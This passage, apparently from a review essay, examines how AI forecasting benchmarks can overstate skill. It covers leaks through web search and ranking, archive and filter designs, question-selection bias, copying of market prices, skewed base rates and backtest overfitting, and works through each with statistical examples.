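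The gap between 0.242 and 0.108 is not the average inflation from using a date filter, because El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions for having a page that revealed the answer. They also supplied only the leaking pages, whereas a real search would mix a few of them with many clean ones.

If the full gap of 0.134 applied to the 41% of questions with such a page, and leakage had no effect on the rest, the average inflation would be roughly 0.055. Weaker leaks would increase this figure, while a forecaster that reads only ten pages would miss many of the leaks, which would reduce it. Still, it is almost twice the 0.03 that separated Halawi and colleagues' system from the crowd.

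### Ranking bias

A search can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also searched for "jan 6" before 2020. One of the top results had the wrong date. Another explained how the Electoral College works, and they attribute this result to the events at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. This second example is less convincing, because Congress already counted electoral votes on 6 January before 2021.

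The likely cause is that Google ranks old pages with today's software, which reflects what people have written and searched for since. Nobody can confirm this for a particular search without knowing what Google would have returned at the time, so Paleka and colleagues present this explanation as a strong hypothesis.

A filter on page content can't remove this bias, because it checks whether each page's text was public by the as-of date. A 2015 article about the institute passes that check, but ranking it above other pages about Wuhan can still leak information. Suppose 10,000 pages from before December 2018 mention Wuhan and 50 of them are about the institute. Ten pages picked at random would include at least one of the 50 only about 5% of the time. If half of the top ten results are about the institute, a forecaster estimating the risk of a pandemic has received a hint, even though every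 article passes the filter.

Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a method that contains no knowledge from after the as-of date. One option is TF-IDF, which scores a page by how often it uses the words in the search and gives more weight to rare words. Another is an embedding model from before that date. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Both options can make the search worse. TF-IDF, for example, would not match a search for "Starship launch" with an article that describes only the "liftoff" of "SpaceX's rocket".

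### Archives and filters

Researchers have mainly tried two alternatives to a plain date filter. The first is to search a frozen archive, a stored collection of pages as they stood before a given date. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), *FutureSim* (2026) and FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future* (2025) use archives. The second is to search the live web and have another language model remove results that contain information from after the date. OracleProto (Ma and colleagues) and Agentic Time Machine (Chai and colleagues) do this. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, which combines the two methods.

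| Benchmark | Source of pages | What keeps later text out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bench to the Future* | Web pages stored for each question | Storage before the question resolved | Needs a new collection for each new set of questions |
| *Hindcast* | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Time of posting | Covers only 20 Reddit communities |
| *FutureSim* | Stored news articles | Date of each article | Covers only the stored news |
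| OracleProto | Live search | Date limit and a filter model | Loses more than half of the results |
| Agentic Time Machine | Live search | Filter model that knows the answer | Removes some legitimate forecasts |
| FABench | Stored news and Wikipedia, plus live search | Capture date for the archive, filter model for the web | The live half can't be repeated exactly |

### What frozen archives miss

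A copy of a page made on 10 April can't contain news from 20 April, even if the original page changes later. An archive sorted by capture date therefore avoids leaks from updated pages, new sidebars and wrong timestamps. Sorting by the publication date on each page is less reliable, because an editor may have changed an article between its publication and its capture.

An archive can have ranking bias even if its pages contain no later information. *Bench to the Future* sends each query to live Google search and then drops every result that isn't in its archive, so the old pages appear in the order Google ranks them now. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the benchmark's developers acknowledge this possible bias.

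*Hindcast* ranks Reddit posts with an embedding model from 2025. Most of its as-of dates are 31 January 2026, the last day of the archive, so the model contains little or no information from after that date. It would contain later information if the test set were from early 2024, which the archive also covers. The archive leaves out posts with a score below five, so which posts are included may depend partly on votes cast after the as-of date. This is probably a minor problem, since the posts themselves don't change.

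A bigger drawback is that archives contain much less than the web did at the time. Ye and colleagues tested nine small and medium-sized open models on 216 Polymarket questions, with and without access to the Reddit archive. The archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, and the best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. These gains probably overstate the archive's value, because Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which it strongly supported the eventual outcome.

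Even on these questions, searching the archive often made entertainment forecasts worse. Most of the entertainment questions were about whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved No. The models usually answered correctly without search, but when they searched, they found enthusiastic posts from fans and treated them as evidence for Yes. Across eight models, searching changed right answers to wrong ones 31 more times than it changed wrong answers to right ones. A forecaster with the whole web might have found sales or streaming figures to weigh against the fans' posts. When an archive is this narrow, a poor score may be due as much to missing pages as to the forecaster's ability.

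*FutureSim* releases stored news in chronological order over a single period to test how well an agent adapts as events unfold. The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up company announcements or government databases that are missing from the news collection.

Wang and colleagues point out that the second version of *Bench to the Future* collects pages for each question while the question is still open. Researchers must therefore plan each new set of questions in advance. A general news archive that collects articles continuously lets them write questions for any past date it covers.

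### Filtering live search

OracleProto first limits each search by date, then passes the results to a filter model. The filter model receives the as-of date and each result's title, address, text and publication date, but not the question or the answer. It removes any result that mentions an event after the as-of date, including scheduled events, or speculates about that period. It also removes doubtful cases.

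Ma and colleagues ran four models on the same 300 questions and scored them on a weighted measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. The models scored 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 with filtered search, and 72 to 73 with search limited only by date. The filter lowered scores by 13 to 16 points. In their main test, only 11 points separated the best and worst of 27 model configurations, so a system's score could depend more on its filter than on its model.

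Leakage doesn't explain all of that drop. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and some of those it removed were schedules and predictions that a forecaster could have read at the time. It also makes obvious mistakes. In a test with an as-of date of April 2026, it removed a page from September 2025 for being too recent.

Ma and colleagues had another model check 10,000 results that the filter had kept. The model flagged 137, or 1.37%, as containing facts from after the as-of date. Human checkers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results. The leak rate among unflagged results could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the true total could be closer to 1.7%.

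A rate of 1.37% per result is higher than it sounds, because a forecaster reads several results. OracleProto allows four searches with five results each. If the filter kept all 20 and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − (1 − 0.0137)²⁰ ≈ 0.24, or about 24%.

Twenty results is the maximum, though, and if the filter keeps about eight of them, the chance of at least one leak is roughly 10%. Leaks are also unlikely to be independent, because a widely reported event tends to appear in several results for the same question. Fewer forecasts would then contain a leak, but those would often contain several. The 1.37% also includes later facts unrelated to the answer.

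A working date filter can also let the answer through if it is given the wrong date. One OracleProto question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded resolution date was 8 June, so the system allowed pages from 7 June, including a race report published that day that named all three. One configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. Another didn't search and was wrong all three times. Someone comparing the two might have mistaken the first configuration's access to the result for better forecasting.

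### Filters that know the answer

Agentic Time Machine gives its filter model the question and the correct answer. The model removes results that reveal the answer and results dated after the time limit. On 61 questions, five agents scored 25 to 37 points lower out of 100 with the filter than with unrestricted web access. This comparison doesn't show how much the filter adds to an ordinary date limit.

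Chai and colleagues checked the filter against their own labels for 150 search outputs and 150 full pages. It missed 2 of 26 leaks in the search outputs and none of 41 in the full pages. One miss involved a question about which film would top the US box office in March 2026. The search result had a listed date of April 2019, but its preview named *Hoppers*, the correct answer.

The filter also blocked 14 of 109 legitimate pages. One was a *Variety* article, published two days before the Oscar nominations were announced, that listed *Bugonia* as a likely nominee for Best Picture. The filter treated this as revealing the answer because *Bugonia* was later nominated. It might have allowed the same article if the film had not been nominated.

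This makes the evidence depend on the outcome, a problem that Wang and colleagues also raise. Suppose three critics predict a nomination and one predicts a snub. If the film is nominated, the filter may remove the three correct predictions and leave the wrong one, which would make a good forecaster look worse. The agent is also told that access is restricted whenever the filter blocks a full page, so it could in principle use which pages were blocked to work out what they contained.

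Chai and colleagues defend strict filtering by arguing that an agent can usually find similar evidence elsewhere, while a single leaked answer ends the forecasting task. That is reasonable for widely reported news, but less so when the only good source is a specialist report. Their filter for search results also lets through undated results that don't reveal the answer, and one of these misled an agent in the Nikkei test. The agent found a preview of an undated LinkedIn post with the closing level from another day and gave that level as its forecast.

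Even correctly removing pages that contain later information can distort a score, as Paleka and colleagues explain. Suppose a journalist wrote in March that a merger would probably fail, then added a line in June saying it had gone through. The filter should remove the page, but a forecaster in March would have read the original version and might have been misled by it. Without that article in the backtest, the forecaster may do better than it would have done at the time.

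Chai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between scores in their filtered backtest and scores in a live test as evidence that their method works. The 11 data points came from only five systems, four of which used the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. The correlation suggests that the backtest ranks systems sensibly, but it gives little information about how much leakage remains, because leakage that raised every system's score equally would leave the correlation unchanged.

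### Combining an archive with filtered search

FABench takes up to half of its search results from an archive and the rest from filtered live search. The archive holds about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all as they stood before the as-of date of 1 July 2026. Its ranking method is word-based and uses statistics only from those documents, so later events can't affect the order of the results.

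For the live half, a filter model removes menus, advertisements and recommended articles, then checks whether the remaining text was public before the as-of date. The model doesn't receive the question or the answer. It accepts forecasts published before that date and withholds pages whose timing is unclear. The system also hides Google's titles and previews, which may reflect later events. An agent gets the same error message for a withheld page as for an unavailable one.

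The filter withheld 16% of pages for containing later information, far fewer than OracleProto's filter removed. Wang and colleagues had 3,087 pages checked again with more reasoning, which changed the decision for 4.3% of them. Only 14 pages passed the first check but failed the second for revealing later information. Both checks used the same model, so those 14 don't include leaks that the model would miss every time.

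Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 287 questions with each source separately and with both. Here are the results for four models that answered nearly every question, converted to Brier scores:

| Model | No search | Archive only | Filtered web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
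| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.192 |

The archive alone provided about four fifths of the improvement from using both sources. Leaked search results can't explain that part of the gain, because the archive contains nothing from after the as-of date. All eight models did slightly better with the filtered web than with the archive, by an average of about 0.008 on the Brier scale. That difference includes the effects of useful pages missing from the archive, leaks that the filter missed and any bias in Google's ranking. Its small size suggests that neither kind of leakage had much effect here. However, the web setting also lacked some of the archive's pages, which could have hidden part of the effect.

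The same filter may not work as well for a much earlier as-of date. The models in the test came out no later than October 2026, so the web had only had a few months to change. El Lahib and colleagues found far more information from after the date limit in searches with limits set several years back.

The archive's gaps were clearest in technology, health and culture. Questions in these areas often ask whether a company will release a product or a regulator will approve a drug, and the best evidence may be on the organization's own website. On FABench's 100-point scale, searching the archive improved culture forecasts by 1.7 points on average, while searching both sources improved them by 5.4. Technology forecasts improved by 3.5 and 6.3 points, respectively. There were only 16 culture questions and 27 technology questions, so the differences could be due to chance.

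Lacking a source can also improve a forecast. One question asked whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September 2026. Every model put the probability at 40% or less when it had only the archive, but four models put it between 50% and 75% when they had only the filtered web. Two of those four gave more weight to a possible launch window shared on social media than to the program head's recent guidance that the launch would come at the end of the year or later. There was no launch by the deadline. A forecaster working in July could have made the same mistake, so the archive made this question easier than it really was.

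Combining the sources didn't clearly improve on using either one alone. An archive with its own ranking is the safest choice for supporting a claim that a system matches the crowd, because a leak in the search results can't explain the score and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. Filtered search is more useful for testing how a system handles the open web. If the two give very different scores on the same questions, the researcher needs to read the pages that caused the difference before accepting the better score.

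## How the choice of questions gives away answers

A forecaster with clean training data and a leak-free archive can sometimes still work out an answer, because a backtest includes only questions that have already resolved. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher building a backtest in 2025 might include the question, with No as the answer. A forecaster that has the test's date can rule out Yes, because the question couldn't have resolved Yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

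Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They compare it to a time traveler from 2035 asking whether people will discover alien life before 2040. The traveler can already know the answer only if it is Yes.

Hiding the date of the test makes the deduction harder, but a model can guess that the test is taking place within a year or two of its own training cutoff. A system can also pick up the pattern without any deduction. If its developer tries many prompts on such questions, the best-scoring prompt may be the one that most often leads the model to answer Yes to questions with distant deadlines.

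### Questions that resolve early

Suppose a researcher finds 1,000 questions that opened two years ago, each about a separate event with a 20% chance of happening within ten years, and keeps only the ones that have resolved. If the events come at a steady rate, about 200 will happen over the ten years, and 40 have happened so far. Those 40 questions resolved Yes. The researcher drops the other 960, which are still open because a question can't resolve No until the ten years are up.

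| Forecast for every question | Brier score on the 40 kept questions | Brier score on all 1,000 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

The forecast of 0.20 is right for the full set but gets a very poor score in the backtest. A forecaster that works out how the researcher selected the questions can get a perfect score without knowing anything about the events.

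Halawi and colleagues' test set of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included questions like this, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set's 914 questions, or about 35, had resolved early in this way. The share was at least 10% in PROPHET, a benchmark by Tao and colleagues (2025) whose questions had all resolved by August 2024.

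A few such questions can matter in a close comparison. If leaked answers raised a system's forecasts from 0.20 to 1 on 3.8% of the questions, its average Brier score would improve by 0.024, which is most of the 0.03 gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd. If the forecasts would otherwise have been 0.6, the improvement would be only 0.006. The smaller figure seems more realistic, because an event that is about to happen often looks likely already. Nobody has shown that the system did benefit, and the crowd couldn't have, since it made its forecasts before anyone had selected the questions.

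The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. For a question with a deadline, this means the deadline must have passed. The Starship question is acceptable in a test run in early 2024, even though it resolved ten days early, because a No would have been certain by 1 May 2023. The Sudan question can't be used until 2036.

This rule would exclude all 1,000 questions in the invented example, including the 40 that have resolved. It also limits how long a backtest's questions can run. If a model's training data ended six months ago and every as-of date comes after that, the longest usable question covers six months. Paleka and colleagues expect this window to keep shrinking as developers replace models faster, and they warn that success on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones.

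Even short-term questions are less plentiful than they seem. On Manifold, more than half of the questions that resolved in each month from July 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Researchers often drop questions with few forecasters to exclude personal ones, such as "Will I lift weights today?" But this also removes many reasonable questions, especially those that resolve quickly, which the remedy for logical leakage requires in large numbers.

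Live tests have a milder version of the problem. One ForecastBench question asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Before the deadline, it can in practice only resolve Yes, so until then it can only improve the scores of forecasters who said Yes. According to Dominus, only 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved two years later. In a live test, this bias goes away as the remaining questions resolve, but a backtest never scores the questions that the researcher dropped.

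### Questions written from later news

Researchers can get many more questions by having a language model write them from news articles. In Daily Oracle, a benchmark by Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), the model reads an article about something that happened and writes a question that someone could supposedly have asked beforehand. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024.

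Nobody would have asked this question without having read the article. An honest forecaster would put the chance close to zero and get a Brier score close to 1, the worst possible. A forecaster that knows where the questions come from would say Yes. Another question asked whether a recall of apple juice would expand to 133,500 cases, a figure so exact that it gives the answer away. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions, though they call the estimate subjective.

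News articles also rarely cover things that didn't happen. A newspaper might report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but it won't report that schools in Washington are staying open. Questions based on articles therefore tend to be about events that took place.

A related problem is survivorship bias, a term from finance for records that leave out whatever failed. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, people could reasonably have asked a forecaster many questions about the company's later results, such as its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which turned out to be zero. But journalists stop writing about a company after it closes, so a model that generates questions from late-2025 news is unlikely to include these. The backtest will then contain too few failures, and a forecaster that always expects companies to survive will look better than it should. Similarly,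 benchmarks that researchers stop using can drop out of the record of AI progress.

Some benchmarks, including Daily Oracle, add slightly altered questions with the opposite answer. If one question asks about a body on a particular street and another asks about a body on a different street, a forecaster can't assume that every oddly specific question resolves Yes. But neither question resembles one that a person would have asked at the time.

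To measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions without articles or search. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, so its training data couldn't have included the later outcomes.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes/no | Over 80% | 50% |
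| Daily Oracle, four options | Up to 80% | 25% |
| Four options, rewritten with a newer model and better prompts | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus | 55% | 50% |

Daily Oracle's four-option result is better documented than its yes/no result, since the appendix that explains the method doesn't give a separate yes/no figure. A model can beat guessing without leakage if it has learned useful base rates, such as how rarely politicians resign by a given deadline. Base rates might explain the Manifold and Metaculus results, but it is hard to see how a model could use them alone to pick the right option out of four 80% of the time.

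### How newer benchmarks choose questions

Some leaks are as simple as a question that contains its own answer. Wang and colleagues report that this was true of over 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight, a 2025 collection written from news, before its developers edited them.

*FutureSim* uses a stricter version of the same method. Its questions take names and other short answers instead of Yes or No, as in "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" A forecaster can't answer this just by knowing that the event took place. The developers started with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles and kept 330 questions. They also used models with web search to find the earliest date on which someone could have inferred each answer.

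That check flagged a question about which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a measles meeting on 13 April 2026. The body named Mexico in January. The model judged that the answer was already clear in November 2025 because Mexico and the United States were the only countries close to losing their measles-free status. The developers discarded the question because its answer was known before the test period began.

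The questions still come from articles that report an outcome, so their wording can imply that something happened. The Nepal question implies that somebody will take office. *FutureSim* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro often lost points by predicting outcomes such as "no new appointment". Some of those forecasts may have been bad, but in questions written from news, "nothing happens" will be the right answer less often than in real life. The developers also removed questions that models couldn't answer even with full web access, in case the recorded answers were wrong, which may also have removed some obscure but valid questions.

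For the second version of *Bench to the Future*, FutureSearch wrote 1,417 questions before the outcomes were known, including whether Pakistan would record 35 polio cases in 2025. Later events can't affect their wording, but dropping questions that haven't resolved could still introduce logical leakage.

Wang and colleagues try to get the same protection for questions written afterwards. For FABench, a language model searches calendars and news from before the as-of date for events that were still pending. Many questions then use a threshold set by a fixed rule, which prevents a model exposed to the result from choosing a more revealing number. One asks whether UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the first quarter.

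The first release doesn't fully follow this design. For geopolitics, sports, culture, weather and some health questions, the model searched the open web, where it had access to outcomes. This doesn't seem to have tilted the answers towards Yes. Excluding health, about 62% of questions resolved Yes both in the topics where the model had this access and in the others. But this comparison wouldn't detect subtler effects on the wording.

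Early resolution also seems to remain a problem. FABench's as-of date is 1 July 2026 and some of its deadlines are at the end of the year, but it includes only questions that had resolved by mid-September. One example in the paper is whether OpenAI will release GPT-6 by 30 September. Nobody could have confirmed a No by mid-September, so a forecaster that knew the selection rule could safely say Yes. An earlier set of questions from March 2026 has deadlines as late as the start of 2028. The remedy of Paleka and colleagues would be to drop every question whose deadline came after the outcomes were collected.

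### Copying the crowd

Many benchmark questions come from prediction platforms, where people have already published forecasts. In May 2023, for example, Manifold users began betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasons. A model that trained on the question's page or finds it through search might copy the forecast.

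To measure improvement on the crowd instead, Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the past market price. A system can add useful information even if it is less accurate than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that did worse than prices from busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices worked better than using the prices alone. Here is an invented example with two questions that both resolved Yes:

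| | First question | Second question | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.085 |
| AI system | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.130 |
| Average of the two | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.076 |

The system helps because its errors differ from the market's. Averaging the market price with a copy of itself would leave the score at 0.085.

ForecastBench shows how much an absolute score can hide. In its main competition, models receive a market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 gave exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and was typically within half a percentage point. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by always submitting the price. These are the results for market questions in August 2026, converted to Brier scores and adjusted for difficulty:

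| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, with the price | 0.102 |
| Copying the price | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 |

The basic models more than halved their Brier score when they saw the price, but they would have done even better by copying it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so their useful contribution is the 0.025 by which their Brier score beat that of the copied price.

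Good Judgment raised the same concern about the top systems, and Dominus has since found that one of the top 30 entries was within half a point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. Two good forecasters with the same evidence should often agree, so this doesn't prove copying. But Cassi's system and the superforecasters couldn't have beaten the price by copying it.

Evaluators can also hide the crowd forecast. FABench blocks 14 prediction-market websites, though a news article that quotes betting odds could still get through. With those sites blocked, six models scored close to the market on the 54 questions that had a matching Polymarket price. This is better evidence of independent skill than a similar result from models that could see the price, but 54 questions is a small sample. Hiding the price tests how well a system forecasts alone. Evaluators can provide the price instead if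 they want to test whether the system would be useful to someone who can already look up the market.

### Topics and base rates

Even with no leakage or copying, the mix of questions affects which forecaster looks best. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 questions about events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with a 50% chance. One forecaster could start from these base rates and learn to predict the rare events perfectly, while another gets moderately better at the even-odds questions.

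| Forecaster | Rare events | Even-odds events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Predicts rare events perfectly | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Somewhat better on even-odds events | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

The third forecaster has the best average, but an insurer or a disaster agency would much rather hire the second. A forecaster who says 5% every time scores well on rare events, so even perfect foresight can improve the score only slightly.

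Checking calibration, which means whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, doesn't solve this. Suppose 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope, and there is one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is much more useful but has worse calibration, because 20% of the favorites won rather than 10%. It gets a slightly better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, where lower is better. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

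Base rates vary even within one project. In the two sets of questions that Wang and colleagues built for March 2026, 22% of the Polymarket questions resolved Yes, compared with 63% of those written by their software. A forecaster who knew only these rates would get a Brier score of 0.173 on the first set and 0.233 on the second. In the later release, the models' average score with search was equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.14 on health questions and 0.26 on culture questions. The same models would therefore look better on a benchmark with more health questions. Many questions can also depend on one event, such as an election, which makes an average score less reliable than it would be with the same number of independent questions.

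Critics have raised similar concerns about ForecastBench. Half of the 6,402 questions in a 2024 breakdown, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce, were about counts of violent events and protests in particular countries. Questions from one template ask whether a country will have more than about ten times its usual number of such events, and these must nearly always resolve No.

That breakdown is a poor guide to the current scores. Each round now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, a split that Dominus confirmed in August 2026, and the overall score gives the two groups equal weight. Conflict counts are one of five sources for the dataset questions. The human baseline rests on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, so equal weighting makes each market question count about nine times as much as a dataset question.

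The market half also contains many easy questions. About half of its questions are priced within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so a forecaster has little room to improve on the market. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that some market questions resemble dataset questions, such as those about commodity prices on a given date, and that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about short-term questions follows from the benchmark's recent start.

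The balance between dataset and market questions can determine which system ranks first. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions, where it was copying prices. The Forecasting Research Institute said in July 2026 that it would update the dataset questions that autumn, which could change the rankings again even if no model improves.

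## Choosing the best of many backtests

A backtest can overstate skill even if nothing has leaked and every question is fair. Developers try many prompts, models and search settings on the same past questions and keep whichever scores best. Part of the best score usually comes from luck on those questions, and that luck won't carry over to new ones. This is called backtest overfitting. Each variant a developer scores counts as a trial, whether or not anyone reports it.

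In *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, Sun and Lyuu (2022) demonstrate the effect on 800 days of simulated prices that follow a random walk, in which every change is pure chance. They searched for the entry day, holding period and other settings that would have made a simple trading rule do best over the first 400 days. The winning rule had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 1.62. Over the next 400 days it lost money, with a ratio of −1.02. On 2,000 other random walks it averaged about zero.

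### How lucky the best trial is

Suppose a developer compares 100 variants with a baseline on 300 questions, and none of the variants is truly better. On a single question, the difference between the baseline's Brier score and a variant's has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the questions are independent, a variant's average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√300, or 0.0115. Most variants will therefore have an average difference close to zero, but the developer keeps only the variant with the best score.

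Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the average size of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

E[max_N] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 variants, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680, or 2.53. On average, the best variant will therefore look better than the baseline by 2.53 × 0.0115, or 0.029. This is about as large as the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd.

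But forecasting questions are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 questions form ten groups of 30, each about one election, war or industry. A prompt that makes the model favor one candidate will improve or worsen its scores on many of the election questions at once. If the Brier differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average rises by a factor of 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9. The 300 questions then provide only as much information as 300/3.9 ≈ 77 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubles to 0.0228, and the best of 100 variants looks 0.058 better.

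| Variants tried | Apparent advantage of the best, 300 independent questions | Same, ten groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.074 |

On either set of questions, luck inflates the best score almost as much over the first ten trials as over the next 990. Correlation can also matter more than the number of trials. Luck inflates the best score more when ten variants are tested on the grouped questions than when 100 are tested on independent ones. Writing more questions about the same ten subjects barely helps. With a within-group correlation of 0.1, ten groups can never provide more information than 100 independent questions, however many questions each group contains.

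Luck raises the best variant's score less when the variants are similar. Two prompts for the same model, for example, will often be right and wrong on the same questions. If every pair of variants has a correlation of ρ, the expected luck of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.8, the 0.029 in the table falls to 0.013. Choosing the best variant is still sensible, because it is at least as likely as any other to be good, but its score on the questions used to choose it is a poor estimate of how it will do on new ones.

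### Betting on one outcome

Choosing the forecaster with the best score also favors gambling when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts, as of September 2024, what will happen in US politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the November 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under both possible winners and average the two. A forecaster that assumes the same winner for every question has a worse expected score but a better chance of coming first.

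Their toy model replaces the election with a hidden toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, every question has a 2/3 chance of resolving Yes, and if it lands tails, a 1/3 chance. They use logarithmic scores, but Brier scores give the same ranking:

| Forecast on every question | Expected score if heads | Expected score if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (bets on heads) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
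| 1/3 (bets on tails) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 (honest) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With enough questions, one of the two gamblers will almost always win, even though the honest forecaster scores best on average. The winner scores about 0.222 in the backtest, but its expected score after the next toss is 0.278, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. Whoever comes first has usually been lucky, so the winning score overstates ability, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

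Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They don't know whether language models do this, because models often give inconsistent answers to related questions. But a developer can get the same result by accident, by picking the prompt with the best backtest score. Among 100 prompts, some will happen to make the model lean toward the eventual election winner, and one of those will probably score best.

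The suggested remedy is to test over several separate periods, each with its own as-of date. Moving only the resolution dates isn't enough, because with an as-of date of September 2024, questions about 2025 and 2026 both depend on the 2024 election. In the toy model, a gambler tested over four periods has to guess right all four times to beat the honest forecaster, a 1 in 16 chance. Among 100 variants that gamble at random, about six would still succeed. Using several periods makes a lucky winner less likely, but the developer still has to account for the number of variants tried.

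### The Sharpe ratio and minimum backtest length

Finance has had this problem for much longer, because anyone with a computer and a table of past prices can test thousands of trading rules. Several of the remedies used in finance rely on the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A fund that earns an average of 6% a year more than government bills, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

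For a forecaster, the equivalent is the average Brier advantage over a baseline divided by the standard deviation of that advantage across questions. An advantage of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.2 per question. Multiplying the ratio by the square root of the number of questions gives the number of standard errors between the average advantage and zero, which is 3.46 for 300 independent questions. This calculation treats the results as independent, so it does not account for a bet on a cause that several questions share.

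Bailey and colleagues use the expected luck of the best trial to work out how much data a backtest needs. With y years of returns, the estimated yearly Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill has a standard error of about 1/√y. The best of N such strategies will therefore have a ratio of about E[max_N]/√y. Ten trials on one year of data produce a winner with a ratio of 1.57 on average, which would look impressive in a sales brochure. Setting this expression equal to a target ratio SR and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

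y ≈ (E[max_N] / SR)² < 2 ln N / SR².

With five years of data, a researcher can try only 45 independent strategies before the best worthless one has an expected ratio of 1.

The same calculation gives a minimum number of questions. If σ is the standard deviation of the Brier difference and d is the advantage a developer wants to claim, the backtest needs about (σ × E[max_N] / d)² independent questions. Here are the results for 100 variants and a standard deviation of 0.2:

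| Claimed advantage | Independent questions | Questions in groups of 30 with correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 285 | 1,110 (37 groups) |
| 0.01 | 2,560 | 9,990 (333 groups) |

Halawi and colleagues had 914 test questions. That is enough to support an advantage of 0.03 if the questions are close to independent, but far too few to support one of 0.01.

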